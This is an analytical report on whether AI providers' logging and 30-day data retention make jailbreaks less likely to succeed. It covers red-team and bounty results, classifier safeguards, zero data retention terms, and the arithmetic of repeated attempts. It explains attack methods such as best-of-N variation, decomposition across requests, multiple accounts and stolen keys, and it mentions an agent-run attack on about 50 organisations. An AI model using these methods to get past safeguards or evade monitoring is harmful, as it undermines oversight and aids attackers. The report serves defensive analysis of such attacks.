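# Does logging user data make jailbreaks of AI systems less likely to succeed?

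## What jailbreaks are and what AI providers record

Companies that run large AI models train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with breaking into a bank's network, and add software that blocks those requests when the training fails. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to produce what these safeguards should block. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began to require 30 days of storage for all prompts and outputs from its most capable models, even for businesses whose contracts had previously ruled out storage. One reason it gave, in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, was to detect jailbreaks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, answered in August with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), a plan to look for misuse without its staff seeing customers' text. Anthropic announced a similar option in September. Whether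 keeping records of what users do makes jailbreaks less likely to succeed depends on the kind of attack and on what exactly the provider records.

### Jailbreaks and their neighbours

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whereas in prompt injection someone else hides hostile instructions in material the model will read for the user, such as a web page, an email or a code file. A thief who steals a company's access key can use the model at the company's expense without having to trick the model. One incident can combine these attacks, since a thief can send jailbreaks through a stolen key. A jailbreaker's attempts normally appear in their own account history, but prompt injection and key theft appear in the victim's, so a provider that bans the account punishes the victim.

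Jailbreaks also vary in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also includes a milder grade, the minor jailbreak, which only gets past blocks that the company had set up as a precaution around probably harmless requests. Anthropic gave this grade to a method that Amazon researchers had used to make the company's Claude Fable 5 model point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Every weaker model that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was grading its own product, and it noted that the industry had no agreed scale to check the grade against.

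Anthropic has started drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can get it. A jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries rates as less severe than one that works on the first try, and it also leaves more evidence for the provider to find.

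Some attacks fit in a single request, but others need many. In a best-of-N attack, the attacker sends slight variations of one request, hundreds of them in Anthropic's description, in the hope that one gets through. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI also worries about people who coordinate across several accounts or pass off a threat as routine research. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

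Detecting each of these attacks takes different information. A best-of-N attack tends to produce many refusals, so a count of blocked requests might reveal it. A decomposition attack may produce no refusals, and a reviewer or a program has to see the requests together to work out their combined purpose. If the attacker uses several accounts, the provider must first link them. The distinction between attacks that use one request and attacks that use many is also not sharp, because an attacker may need hundreds of tries to find a jailbreak that then works the first time for anyone who copies it.

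### The path of a request

A customer might ask Claude Fable 5 about a flaw in a piece of software. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved partners. One defence is the model's training, which may lead it to decline the request. Another is a set of safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs as they occur and can block them.

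Classifiers miss some misuse and block some legitimate requests. Anthropic therefore sets them to block a band of requests that are probably benign, which it calls the safety margin, and it made this band much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin produces more false positives, meaning legitimate requests or users wrongly flagged as misuse. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained another classifier to detect the reported method, and accepted that it would also flag more harmless coding and debugging work. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the customer gets a notice and the system sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

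Providers also keep records of exchanges with their models. Businesses mostly reach a model through an API, the interface their own software uses to call it. OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs for its API may contain prompts, responses and metadata derived from them, such as classifier outputs. Later analysis uses this kind of material. Microsoft, which sells models from OpenAI and others through its Foundry service, looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests abuse. When it finds some, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review, first by AI models and then by employees where necessary.

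Enforcement is what the provider does after detection. Google may email the developer, limit use temporarily, suspend access or, for serious violations, close the account permanently, according to its *Abuse monitoring* policy for the Gemini API. A developer facing suspension or closure can appeal. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, may also suspend a customer who doesn't answer its questions, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

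A classifier can stop the request it is checking, but logs are usually analysed after the answer has been sent. Any protection from that analysis therefore applies to later requests, whether from the same attacker or from others.

### Five activities that people confuse

Arguments about privacy and safety tend to conflate logging, data retention, automated monitoring, human review and training, although a provider can do most of these without the others. Logging means recording something about a request, anything from a simple count to the full text. Data retention means keeping prompts and outputs for a set period after the model has answered. In automated monitoring, software analyses the traffic, and in human review, an employee reads it. Training uses the traffic to build a model.

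Microsoft's automated review stores no prompts or outputs. For customers approved for "modified abuse monitoring", Microsoft drops storage and human review, but the automated check can still lead to throttled or suspended access. Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days for a version of its Gemini 4 Argon model labelled "Cyber Permissive", but it has no right to let staff read the logs of customers who have signed its master agreement. Anthropic applies special retention and access rules to models above a certain level of capability, which it calls Covered Models. By default, none of its staff can read the retained conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag, and every access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter.

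Providers may store chats temporarily without training on them, although training is the use people most readily assume, and a promise not to train does not mean that the text is deleted, Business Standard cautioned in a comparison of providers. For example, OpenAI does not use ChatGPT's temporary chats to improve its models but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. In consumer products, the user's settings often determine whether chats are used for training. Google trains on Gemini chats if a setting called Keep Activity is on, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user allows training, according to *How long do you store my data?*

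Google allows itself to train models on Gemini API abuse logs only if it uses those models specifically for policy enforcement, so it can train a classifier on recorded jailbreak attempts. In Anthropic's newer system, customers hold the stored text, and Anthropic does not train models or classifiers on it.

### Kinds of record

A count of blocked requests reveals the least about users. Google comes close to recording only this for approved customers of its Gemini API. According to *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*, it removes the text, IP addresses and account IDs before writing a log entry. Google could count such entries, but it could hardly tell from them that 300 failed attempts came from one person.

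Account metadata reveals more, such as who the customer is, how much it uses the service and what it pays. OpenAI classifies this as "system data" and applies different rules to it than to customers' content. Classifier results reveal about as much, since a score shows what misuse was suspected but not what the person wrote. Anthropic keeps the scores of flagged business chats for up to seven years and the text for up to two, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

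Summaries and other extracts contain more than metadata but less than the full text. OpenAI's August design sends the company only an alert's category and severity. Anthropic's equivalent gives the customer's security team a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. Google may turn logged prompts for its most restricted models into "anonymized shingles". A shingle is a short run of neighbouring words or characters. Two texts that share many shingles are near copies, so shingles would be well suited to finding best-of-N attacks.

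The full text of a conversation is the most revealing record. It gives an analyst the best chance of recognising a decomposition attack, but it may also contain a law firm's merger papers or a patient's medical history.

### Usual retention terms in late 2026

Users of consumer products expect to find their old chats again, so under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* the countdown to deletion starts only when the user deletes something. For API traffic it generally starts when the request arrives. The main providers' standard terms for text, before any special arrangement, were these:

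| Provider | Service | Ordinary text | Flagged or reviewed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Longer if security or law requires |
| Google | Gemini apps | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep Activity off | Up to 3 years after human review |
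| Anthropic | Claude API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| OpenAI | OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Longer if law or protection from harm requires |
| Google | Gemini API | 55 days | 55 days |
| Google | Google Cloud, most Gemini models | No abuse log | Up to 90 days; master-agreement customers exempt |
| Google | Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from Anthropic and OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
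| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's models except open-weight ones | No abuse log | Up to 30 days |
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, with possible human review |

Anthropic's June rule changed nothing for consumers, because the company already kept their chats. It was aimed at businesses that had opted out of storage. Who holds the text also depends on the cloud provider. AWS stores Bedrock traffic itself and does not share it with the model's developer, whereas Google Cloud requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to enable sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

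### What zero data retention covers

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not keep prompts or outputs after processing them. ZDR is a business product, and the provider usually has to approve the customer first. AWS's *Data retention* page gives the most concrete definition, under which AWS writes no request or response data to durable storage and shares none with the model provider. Definitions otherwise vary, and there are many exceptions.

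Several exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR) come from the law. OpenAI must report apparent child sexual abuse material, so even under ZDR it keeps images that its scanner flags for manual review. Anthropic words its exception more broadly. It may store a ZDR customer's text where needed to comply with the law or to combat misuse or harm, and it keeps the classifier results regardless.

A court can override a provider's deletion schedule. In a lawsuit by The New York Times, a court made OpenAI preserve consumer chats and API content indefinitely, including material that users had deleted. OpenAI reported in an update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that this duty ended on 26 September 2025, but it still holds some data from the preceding months. The order did not cover ZDR traffic because OpenAI had never stored it.

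Other gaps come from product features. OpenAI's stored conversations, uploaded files and batch jobs keep data even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). When a Gemini API customer lets the model use Google Search, Google stores data for 30 days, and the customer can't turn this off. According to *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, the same feature on Google Cloud stores only queries derived from the prompts, for up to three days.

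A provider can also withdraw ZDR from particular models. The standard terms in Anthropic's *Covered Models* exclude it for every Fable and Mythos model from version 5 on. Eligible customers can still use ZDR with the Fable models for a limited time (on Bedrock, until 31 December 2026) while they move to the system that Metz described in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Under that system, text is still kept for 30 days, but in the customer's own cloud storage. OpenAI can similarly make a model ineligible for ZDR for an individual customer, after written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep and read the text that its classifiers flag.

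Live safeguards still operate under ZDR. Anthropic's classifiers, usage policy and enforcement, for example, still apply to ZDR traffic. A provider mostly loses the ability to compare requests. OpenAI's established checks for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction separately, so they don't connect hundreds of variations on one forbidden request. A provider that keeps classifier results, as Anthropic does, could still count the failed attempts, but it could not read the successful one afterwards.

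## How attack success is measured and how stored data could change it

An attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that get the attacker the blocked output, or the share of harmful tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. The two can differ widely for the same model, so a provider and a critic can quote very different rates and both be right. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) put 159 harmful requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's leading models. They got a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when they asked each one once in plain form, 41% when they tried up to 100 slight variations of each, and 78% when they tried up to 10,000.

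### What the numbers measure

The success rate per attempt measures how often a casual misuser succeeds. For someone who keeps trying, the relevant figure is the chance of succeeding within N attempts, which means little without the value of N.

Researchers also measure effort, in money or in hours. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 trying 100 variations of each request on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and succeeded on half of the requests. For universal jailbreaks, researchers usually count hours of expert work, because finding the technique is the hard part.

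Time to detection is how long the provider takes to notice an attack after it starts. Success rates usually leave it out, although it determines how much an attacker can do before losing access. To interrupt an attack, detection has to be fast compared with the attack itself. A script that sends ten requests a second can send 10,000 in about 17 minutes, so an overnight review would find the attack only after it had finished.

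These figures need to be read alongside the false positive rate, since a model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on who or what judges the answers, and by what standard. In an experiment reported in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check only looked for refusal phrases. The rate fell to 50% when a language model graded the content of the same kind of answers. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every apparent success by hand, but they counted incomplete answers as successes. Anthropic's researchers have generally required at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Rates from different research groups are therefore hard to compare.

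### Fixed test sets, red teams and bounties

A fixed test set is a collection of attack prompts that researchers run against several defences, so that any difference in the results comes from the defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used one to test classifiers that Anthropic had trained to block questions about chemical weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used language models to generate training examples from it. They then tried 5,681 attacks built from methods they had kept out of the training data. Without the classifiers, 86% of the attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded, and with them fewer than 5% did.

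In another fixed test in the same paper, the researchers replayed a tenth of the prompts that people had sent during a bounty programme, and only 14% succeeded against an ordinary safety-trained model. A classifier on the inputs cut that to 2%, and adding one on the outputs cut it to 0.5%. The 14% was probably lower than the 86% in the other test mainly because the prompts were selected differently. The 86% test used a larger set, from which the researchers had removed every prompt that failed to get harmful output from a model with no safety training. The bounty prompts still included failed attempts and questions that participants had reworded until they were no longer really harmful. Even the model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of them.

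A fixed test is good for comparing defences but poor for estimating how often real attackers will succeed. Its prompts also can't react to the defence. In adaptive red teaming, people or programs attack a working system and change their approach whenever it blocks them. This shows roughly how long the defence holds against someone trying to beat it, though the result depends heavily on who the attacker is.

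A bug bounty opens red teaming to a larger group of outsiders with different ideas and pays for each success. Anthropic received 800 applications for its 2024 programme and invited 405 people. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and paid out $95,000. The prize rules affect what participants look for. In this programme, they could collect once their answers reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to improve a jailbreak beyond that. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than beaten the classifiers, for example with answers that scored points by being very long.

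### What real-time defences achieve

In the 2024 bounty, an estimated 183 active participants spent between 3,200 and 7,400 hours attacking a prototype. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model gives. One report seemed to, but the researchers traced the result to a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

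The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too many for a commercial product. The later version, which cut attack success from 86% to under 5%, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. By early 2025, Anthropic had shown that the prototype could withstand determined people and that the later version was practical to deploy, but the bounty participants never attacked the later version.

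*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) largely closed this gap by red teaming systems that refused very little normal traffic. The main change was to have a classifier read each answer together with the question, because an answer in coded language can look innocent on its own. In the final version, a detector that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

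| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The trend is in the right direction, but it rests on very few vulnerabilities. The final system had one discovery in 198,000 queries, so a standard 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand, which includes the previous generation's figure. The evidence on universal jailbreaks is a little stronger. Participants found four attacks that got answers to all eight questions from the previous generation, after 27 hours of work on average, and none on the final system in about 1,700 hours. They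 found none on the two-stage version either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Government testers have had more success than bounty hunters. The British government's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but this was taking longer. For two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes with a publicly known method on the earlier system and more than 7 hours with a new method on the later one. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

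Progress has been uneven, however. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute said that the latest models from some providers might take his team 30 minutes to jailbreak, and others five hours. The institute also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, and attributed most of the difference in resistance to the effort that companies put into their defences. More recently, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* described a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

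### The tests of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic introduced its 30-day storage rule for Fable 5, so the model's pre-launch tests are especially relevant. The system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the model in June 2026, describes several. They concern cyberattacks rather than weapons, and many of the tasks require the model to carry out a long series of actions instead of answering one question.

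The AI Security Institute tested the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they had extended it to tasks with several steps. It sometimes worked on these, but they could not reliably get the model to complete a long task from start to finish. The institute was still testing when Fable 5 came out. It warned that the results were interim and that the time it had needed did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models.

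A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, or perhaps 1,000 hours of work, and produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one of the simpler tasks. A private bounty drew 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks. These are good results, but only the private group attacked Fable 5 itself. The public participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. Neither group had API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

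Anthropic's automated red teamer was an AI agent that could direct the target model for up to 400 turns, start again when blocked, and break a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, got Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser after spending five days adapting an attack it had already developed against an earlier version.

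Anthropic expected the safeguards to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts, but did not claim they were unbreakable. In the same system card, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had put robust blocking ahead of precision in order to launch sooner, which gave the safeguards some of their strength to the detriment of users. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the results describe an earlier version.

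### Testers kept their accounts

An ordinary customer who triggered hundreds of blocks might lose access, but the people in these tests evidently kept theirs. Sharma and colleagues counted a participant as active only after at least 15 queries and three blocks. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries as red teaming only if they came from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. Anthropic had invited these people to attack its systems and given them special access to do so, which implies that they were exempt from bans, though this is not stated in the papers. The Fable 5 agent was apparently exempt too, since it could start over after each block. Hughes and colleagues could send a model up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 harmful requests, partly using computing credits from Anthropic.

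The published figures therefore measure only the real-time safeguards. The AI Security Institute lists finding and banning malicious users as a separate kind of safeguard, which none of these tests included. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final 2026 system took 30 hours to find, or about 3,400 attempts at that campaign's average pace of about 114 an hour. A real attacker might have had to open many new accounts, or might have given up.

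The bounty results show how much the real-time safeguards leave for stored data to address. For Fable 5, that was a small number of narrow jailbreaks, plus whatever a government laboratory could achieve with more time. The results therefore aren't evidence that stored data is unnecessary, but they also aren't evidence that it works, because it had no chance to affect them.

### How stored data could stop an attacker between attempts

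Stored data can lower attack success only if a person or program uses it to change what happens to later requests. Storage alone does not stop a jailbreak that works on the first try, because the attacker already has the output.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It therefore tries to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and relies on monitoring to detect and shut down the attacks that succeed. It gave this approach as the reason for its 30-day rule.

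The most direct way for records to help is to let the provider cut off an attacker who is still trying. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001 and that the attempts are independent of each other. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)^N

An attacker who can make 10,000 attempts succeeds with a probability of about 99.995%. If the provider bans the account after 50 attempts, the probability falls to 4.9%, even though the safeguards themselves are no better.

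But the attacker can open more accounts. With 20 accounts and 50 attempts on each, the attacker gets 1,000 attempts, and the chance of success is back up to 63%. To keep it below 10%, the provider would have to stop the attacker after about 105 attempts in total, which means recognising that the third account belongs to the same person as the first two. So the value of the ban depends mostly on how hard it is to get another account and whether the provider can link accounts.

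The ban itself requires very little data. If each failed attempt triggers a classifier, the provider only needs to count blocked requests for each account and can throw away the text. Cunningham and colleagues used this kind of filter to identify red teamers. It looked for users with a refusal rate above 5%, which is 100 times the average for normal traffic on their final system. A live counter would also act much faster than a later review of logs. The provider has to react within five seconds to stop the script that sends ten requests a second at its 50th attempt.

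Counting a customer's blocked requests works only if false positives are rare. When a system wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests, the average legitimate customer reaches 50 blocks after 100,000 requests. With the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, that customer would have reached 50 after fewer than 120 requests. Averages also obscure the people most likely to be wrongly flagged, such as a security engineer whose normal work looks suspicious all day. To distinguish that engineer from an attacker, the provider probably needs to know more than the number of blocks.

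A count also doesn't help against a decomposition attack that never triggers the classifiers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* bases much of its case for storing data on such misuse, which can be spread over many sessions and accounts. The company argues that it has to keep data for some time to connect the requests. Whether analysing requests together catches more of these attacks has to be tested, because it can't be worked out from the arithmetic of repeated attempts.

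### The calculation against a measured attack

The example assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which can be far from true. Hughes and colleagues got harmful answers to 41% of their requests within 100 attempts. If all the requests had been equally hard, p would have been about 0.005, and nearly every request would have produced a harmful answer within 10,000 attempts. In fact, 22% of them did not.

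The explanation is that some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. In experiments on a stronger form of the attack, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found one group of requests that succeeded on nearly every try and a long tail that rarely did. In an extreme case, one harmful request in a thousand would always work and the rest never would. The average success rate per attempt would still be 0.001, but a ban after 50 attempts would achieve nothing, because the attacker would either succeed on the first attempt or never succeed.

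Hughes and colleagues found that their results roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

where ASR is the share of requests jailbroken within N attempts, and a and b are constants that they fitted to each model. Success keeps rising under this curve, but ever more slowly. Running such a curve through the two published points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000) gives about 34% at 50 attempts and 62% at 1,000. A ban after 50 attempts would thus have cut the attacker's success from 78% of requests to about a third. In the simple example, the same ban cut it from near certainty to one in twenty. Twenty accounts would have brought it most of the way back in both cases.

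These figures are rough. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. The attempts also weren't strictly independent, because the researchers drew them in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out. The experiment is nearly two years old, and the model had none of the classifiers that now protect Fable 5. Even so, a limit on attempts should still help most against moderately difficult requests, because the easy ones succeed before the limit applies and the hardest would fail anyway.

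Human attackers also depart from the model because they learn from failed attempts. Someone who loses an account after 50 failures starts the next one with a better idea of what to try. Their chance of success per attempt rises over time, so new accounts are more useful to them than the formula implies.

### Retraining, fewer false positives and deterrence

A ban also does little once a jailbreak exists. When Hughes and colleagues sent their successful prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet again, the prompts worked 46% of the time. An attacker with such a prompt, or anyone they share it with, needs only two or three attempts, too few for any plausible limit to stop them. The provider has to change the safeguards so that the technique stops working.

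Stored conversations could help the provider find a jailbreak technique and train a classifier to recognise it. A count of blocked requests is nearly useless for this, because a successful jailbreak is one that the classifiers did not block. The provider has to look for it among the exchanges they allowed, and needs the text to see how it worked. The case for keeping full conversations looks better for this purpose than for bans.

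Recorded attacks can also come from sources other than customers. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic conversations and AI-generated attacks, and took their examples of harmless text from contractors rather than from production traffic. Anthropic achieved the drop from 86% to under 5% this way. Bounty programmes supply attacks written by people who have agreed to have them recorded. Customers' data could add techniques that real criminals use and no tester has thought of. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that training data closer to production traffic could produce better classifiers. Experiments can directly test how much a classifier gains from training on recorded attacks.

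Stored data could also help by reducing false positives. Stricter blocking stops more attacks, but it annoys more legitimate users, and at some point they leave. If reviewers can read a sample of blocked requests and find the harmless ones, the company can retrain the classifier to let those through. It can then be stricter about everything else without driving away as many users. Fable 5 has a lot of room to reduce false positives because Anthropic set a large safety margin for it.

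Measuring how often a classifier wrongly blocks requests takes little stored data. The provider can measure the overall block rate without keeping any text by running the classifier on live requests and recording the result. Someone has to read the blocked requests to learn whether the blocks were mistakes, but a sample may be enough (Sharma and colleagues used 5,000 conversations to measure refusals), and customers who want their work unblocked have a reason to send in examples.

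Finally, records might deter people from attacking. A provider that can connect a jailbreak to a named customer can close the account or pass the evidence to the police, and someone who expects this may not try. Deterrence would not show up in the usual success rates, because it lowers the number of attempts without changing the chance that each one succeeds. Red teaming can't measure it either, since the testers have permission and are often paid.

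Logging probably best deters people with something to lose, such as an employee using a company account. It should deter a criminal in another country with a stolen access key much less, because the records would lead to the victim of the theft. Stored data could still reveal the theft if the account suddenly behaves differently, which would end the attack without identifying the attacker. Anthropic gives stolen credentials as one of its reasons for monitoring traffic over time.

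## The case for providers keeping conversations for 30 days

Anthropic expects some jailbreaks of its most capable models to succeed, and it wants to be able to detect them afterwards. Its main argument for storing conversations is that some attacks can't be recognised from any single request, so a provider that deletes each request immediately will never find them. This is a good argument for keeping some kind of record, but a weaker one for having the provider keep the full text for 30 days.

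### The rule of 9 June 2026

The rule covers versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and Anthropic can add future models with similar capabilities. It applies wherever the models are available, including Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. It also overrides earlier zero-retention agreements, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out to corporate buyers.

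Customers with ZDR can still keep it for work that doesn't use the covered models. On Anthropic's own platform, they turn on retention only for the workspaces that will use those models. On Microsoft's cloud, the setting applies to a whole subscription, so they need a separate subscription for the covered models. A company can therefore use Fable 5 for its less sensitive work and do the rest on older models, where its data isn't stored.

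Anthropic still logs every access by its approved reviewers, but since June it has loosened the terms for when they may read the stored text. lebovic shared the original wording on the forum Hacker News, in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. Under that version, reviewers could open a conversation only after a flag for potential serious harm or a written request from the customer, and their tools prevented exporting, copying or downloading. The current version requires a "controlled access path", gives a flag for potential harm as one example, and doesn't mention copying. The technical limits may still exist, but Anthropic's page no longer lists them.

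Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days unless the law requires the company to keep it or automated systems have flagged it. In June, the second exception covered only text that was part of a safety investigation, and Anthropic still describes it that way in its list of covered models. Automated flags are presumably much more common than investigations. Anthropic calls the exceptions rare but gives no number, and the rule doesn't limit how long the company can keep flagged text. Its general terms for business customers allow up to two years, and that limit probably applies here too.

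### Attacks that no single request reveals

Besides best-of-N attacks, Anthropic gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that shows up only across many requests. In data extortion, criminals steal a company's files and demand money not to publish them. They might ask a model to sort a folder of documents, estimate a company's revenue and write a firm email about a payment, each of which an ordinary office worker could also ask for.

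OpenAI accepts this premise and mainly disagrees with Anthropic about who has to hold and see the text. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask the same questions, but together they give a reason to look closer.

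Stolen credentials are the best reason to apply the 30-day rule to customers with zero data retention (ZDR). A provider usually has to approve a business for ZDR, so few attackers are likely to have such an account in their own name. But an attacker who steals an access key also gets the victim's privacy terms, and the attacker's requests appear to come from a trusted customer. The main warning sign may be a sudden change in that customer's behavior, which the provider can't notice without some record of the customer's normal use.

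Jailbreaks of these models could also do more harm. Anthropic thinks the model underlying Fable 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could give an attacker some of that help, so even a low success rate is a concern.

### When the classifiers fail

Anthropic describes its classifiers as one part of a larger set of safeguards that includes offline monitoring, which analyzes traffic after the model has answered. The company might need this monitoring when its classifiers are not running. From May 2025 until April 2026, for example, contractors who gave feedback on Claude's answers used it without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The gap affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report of the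 same name.

The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the recording of their flags, so Anthropic had no scores to review, but it did have transcripts. When it checked them with a newer model, it found 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from red teaming, and no evidence of concerning misuse in any of them. A count of blocked requests would have been useless, because the system hadn't been blocking anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has other such gaps it doesn't know about.

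This is probably the strongest evidence for keeping full text, but it concerns contractors rather than customers, and the review reassured Anthropic but didn't stop an attack. Under a 30-day limit, reviewers could also have checked only about the last of the eleven months.

When Anthropic announced the rule, it also said it wanted to defend against new jailbreaks and to find and reduce false positives. Both depend on reading examples, so they are also reasons to keep text rather than counts.

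### The Risk Report's claim about real attacks

The Risk Report, published in August, covers the dangers from Anthropic's models between February and July 2026. In a passage quoted by Axios, Anthropic expects the 30-day rule to be unpopular and to pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". It still considers the rule essential for detecting and preventing sophisticated attacks that span several requests. Some of the harm to its business has already occurred. Nvidia, for example, restricted Anthropic's models to less sensitive work, according to Global Security Mag. Because Anthropic accepts such losses, it probably believes its own argument, though it could still be wrong.

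*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also says in summary that Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customer's own systems, data, employees or customers, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This is the most direct support for the rule, because the customer whose data Anthropic stores is also the one it protects. But the summary doesn't include how many attacks there were, how long they had been running, or whether Anthropic needed the text of the requests to find them.

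The report covers events up to 15 July, only five weeks after the rule took effect, so Anthropic probably caught most of these attacks in traffic it was already storing under its ordinary terms. The cases in Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (2026) have the same limitation, since they involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule doesn't cover. Both sets of cases suggest that records help, but they don't show how much Anthropic gains by also storing the traffic of customers who used to have ZDR.

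Anthropic also had a reason to present the rule favourably. The rule appears in a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a leading AI company. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, described that section as bragging. He gave Anthropic some credit for its safeguards but thought it could not be objective about whether its work did more good than harm.

### Logs as ordinary security practice

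Many security practitioners find the rule unremarkable. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that the complaints reminded him of the early days of cloud computing, when companies objected to having their data on Google's servers and then got used to it. He argued that organisations already keep database logs and records of email and other activity, and that AI does not change the need for them. For data too sensitive to be stored for 30 days, he advised running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on one's own machines, as his firm does.

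*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* similarly calls the company's reasoning a standard argument for keeping security records, because checking events one at a time misses campaigns. The security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe endorsed Anthropic's approach on the original June page, but a customer's endorsement on its supplier's own website is weak evidence.

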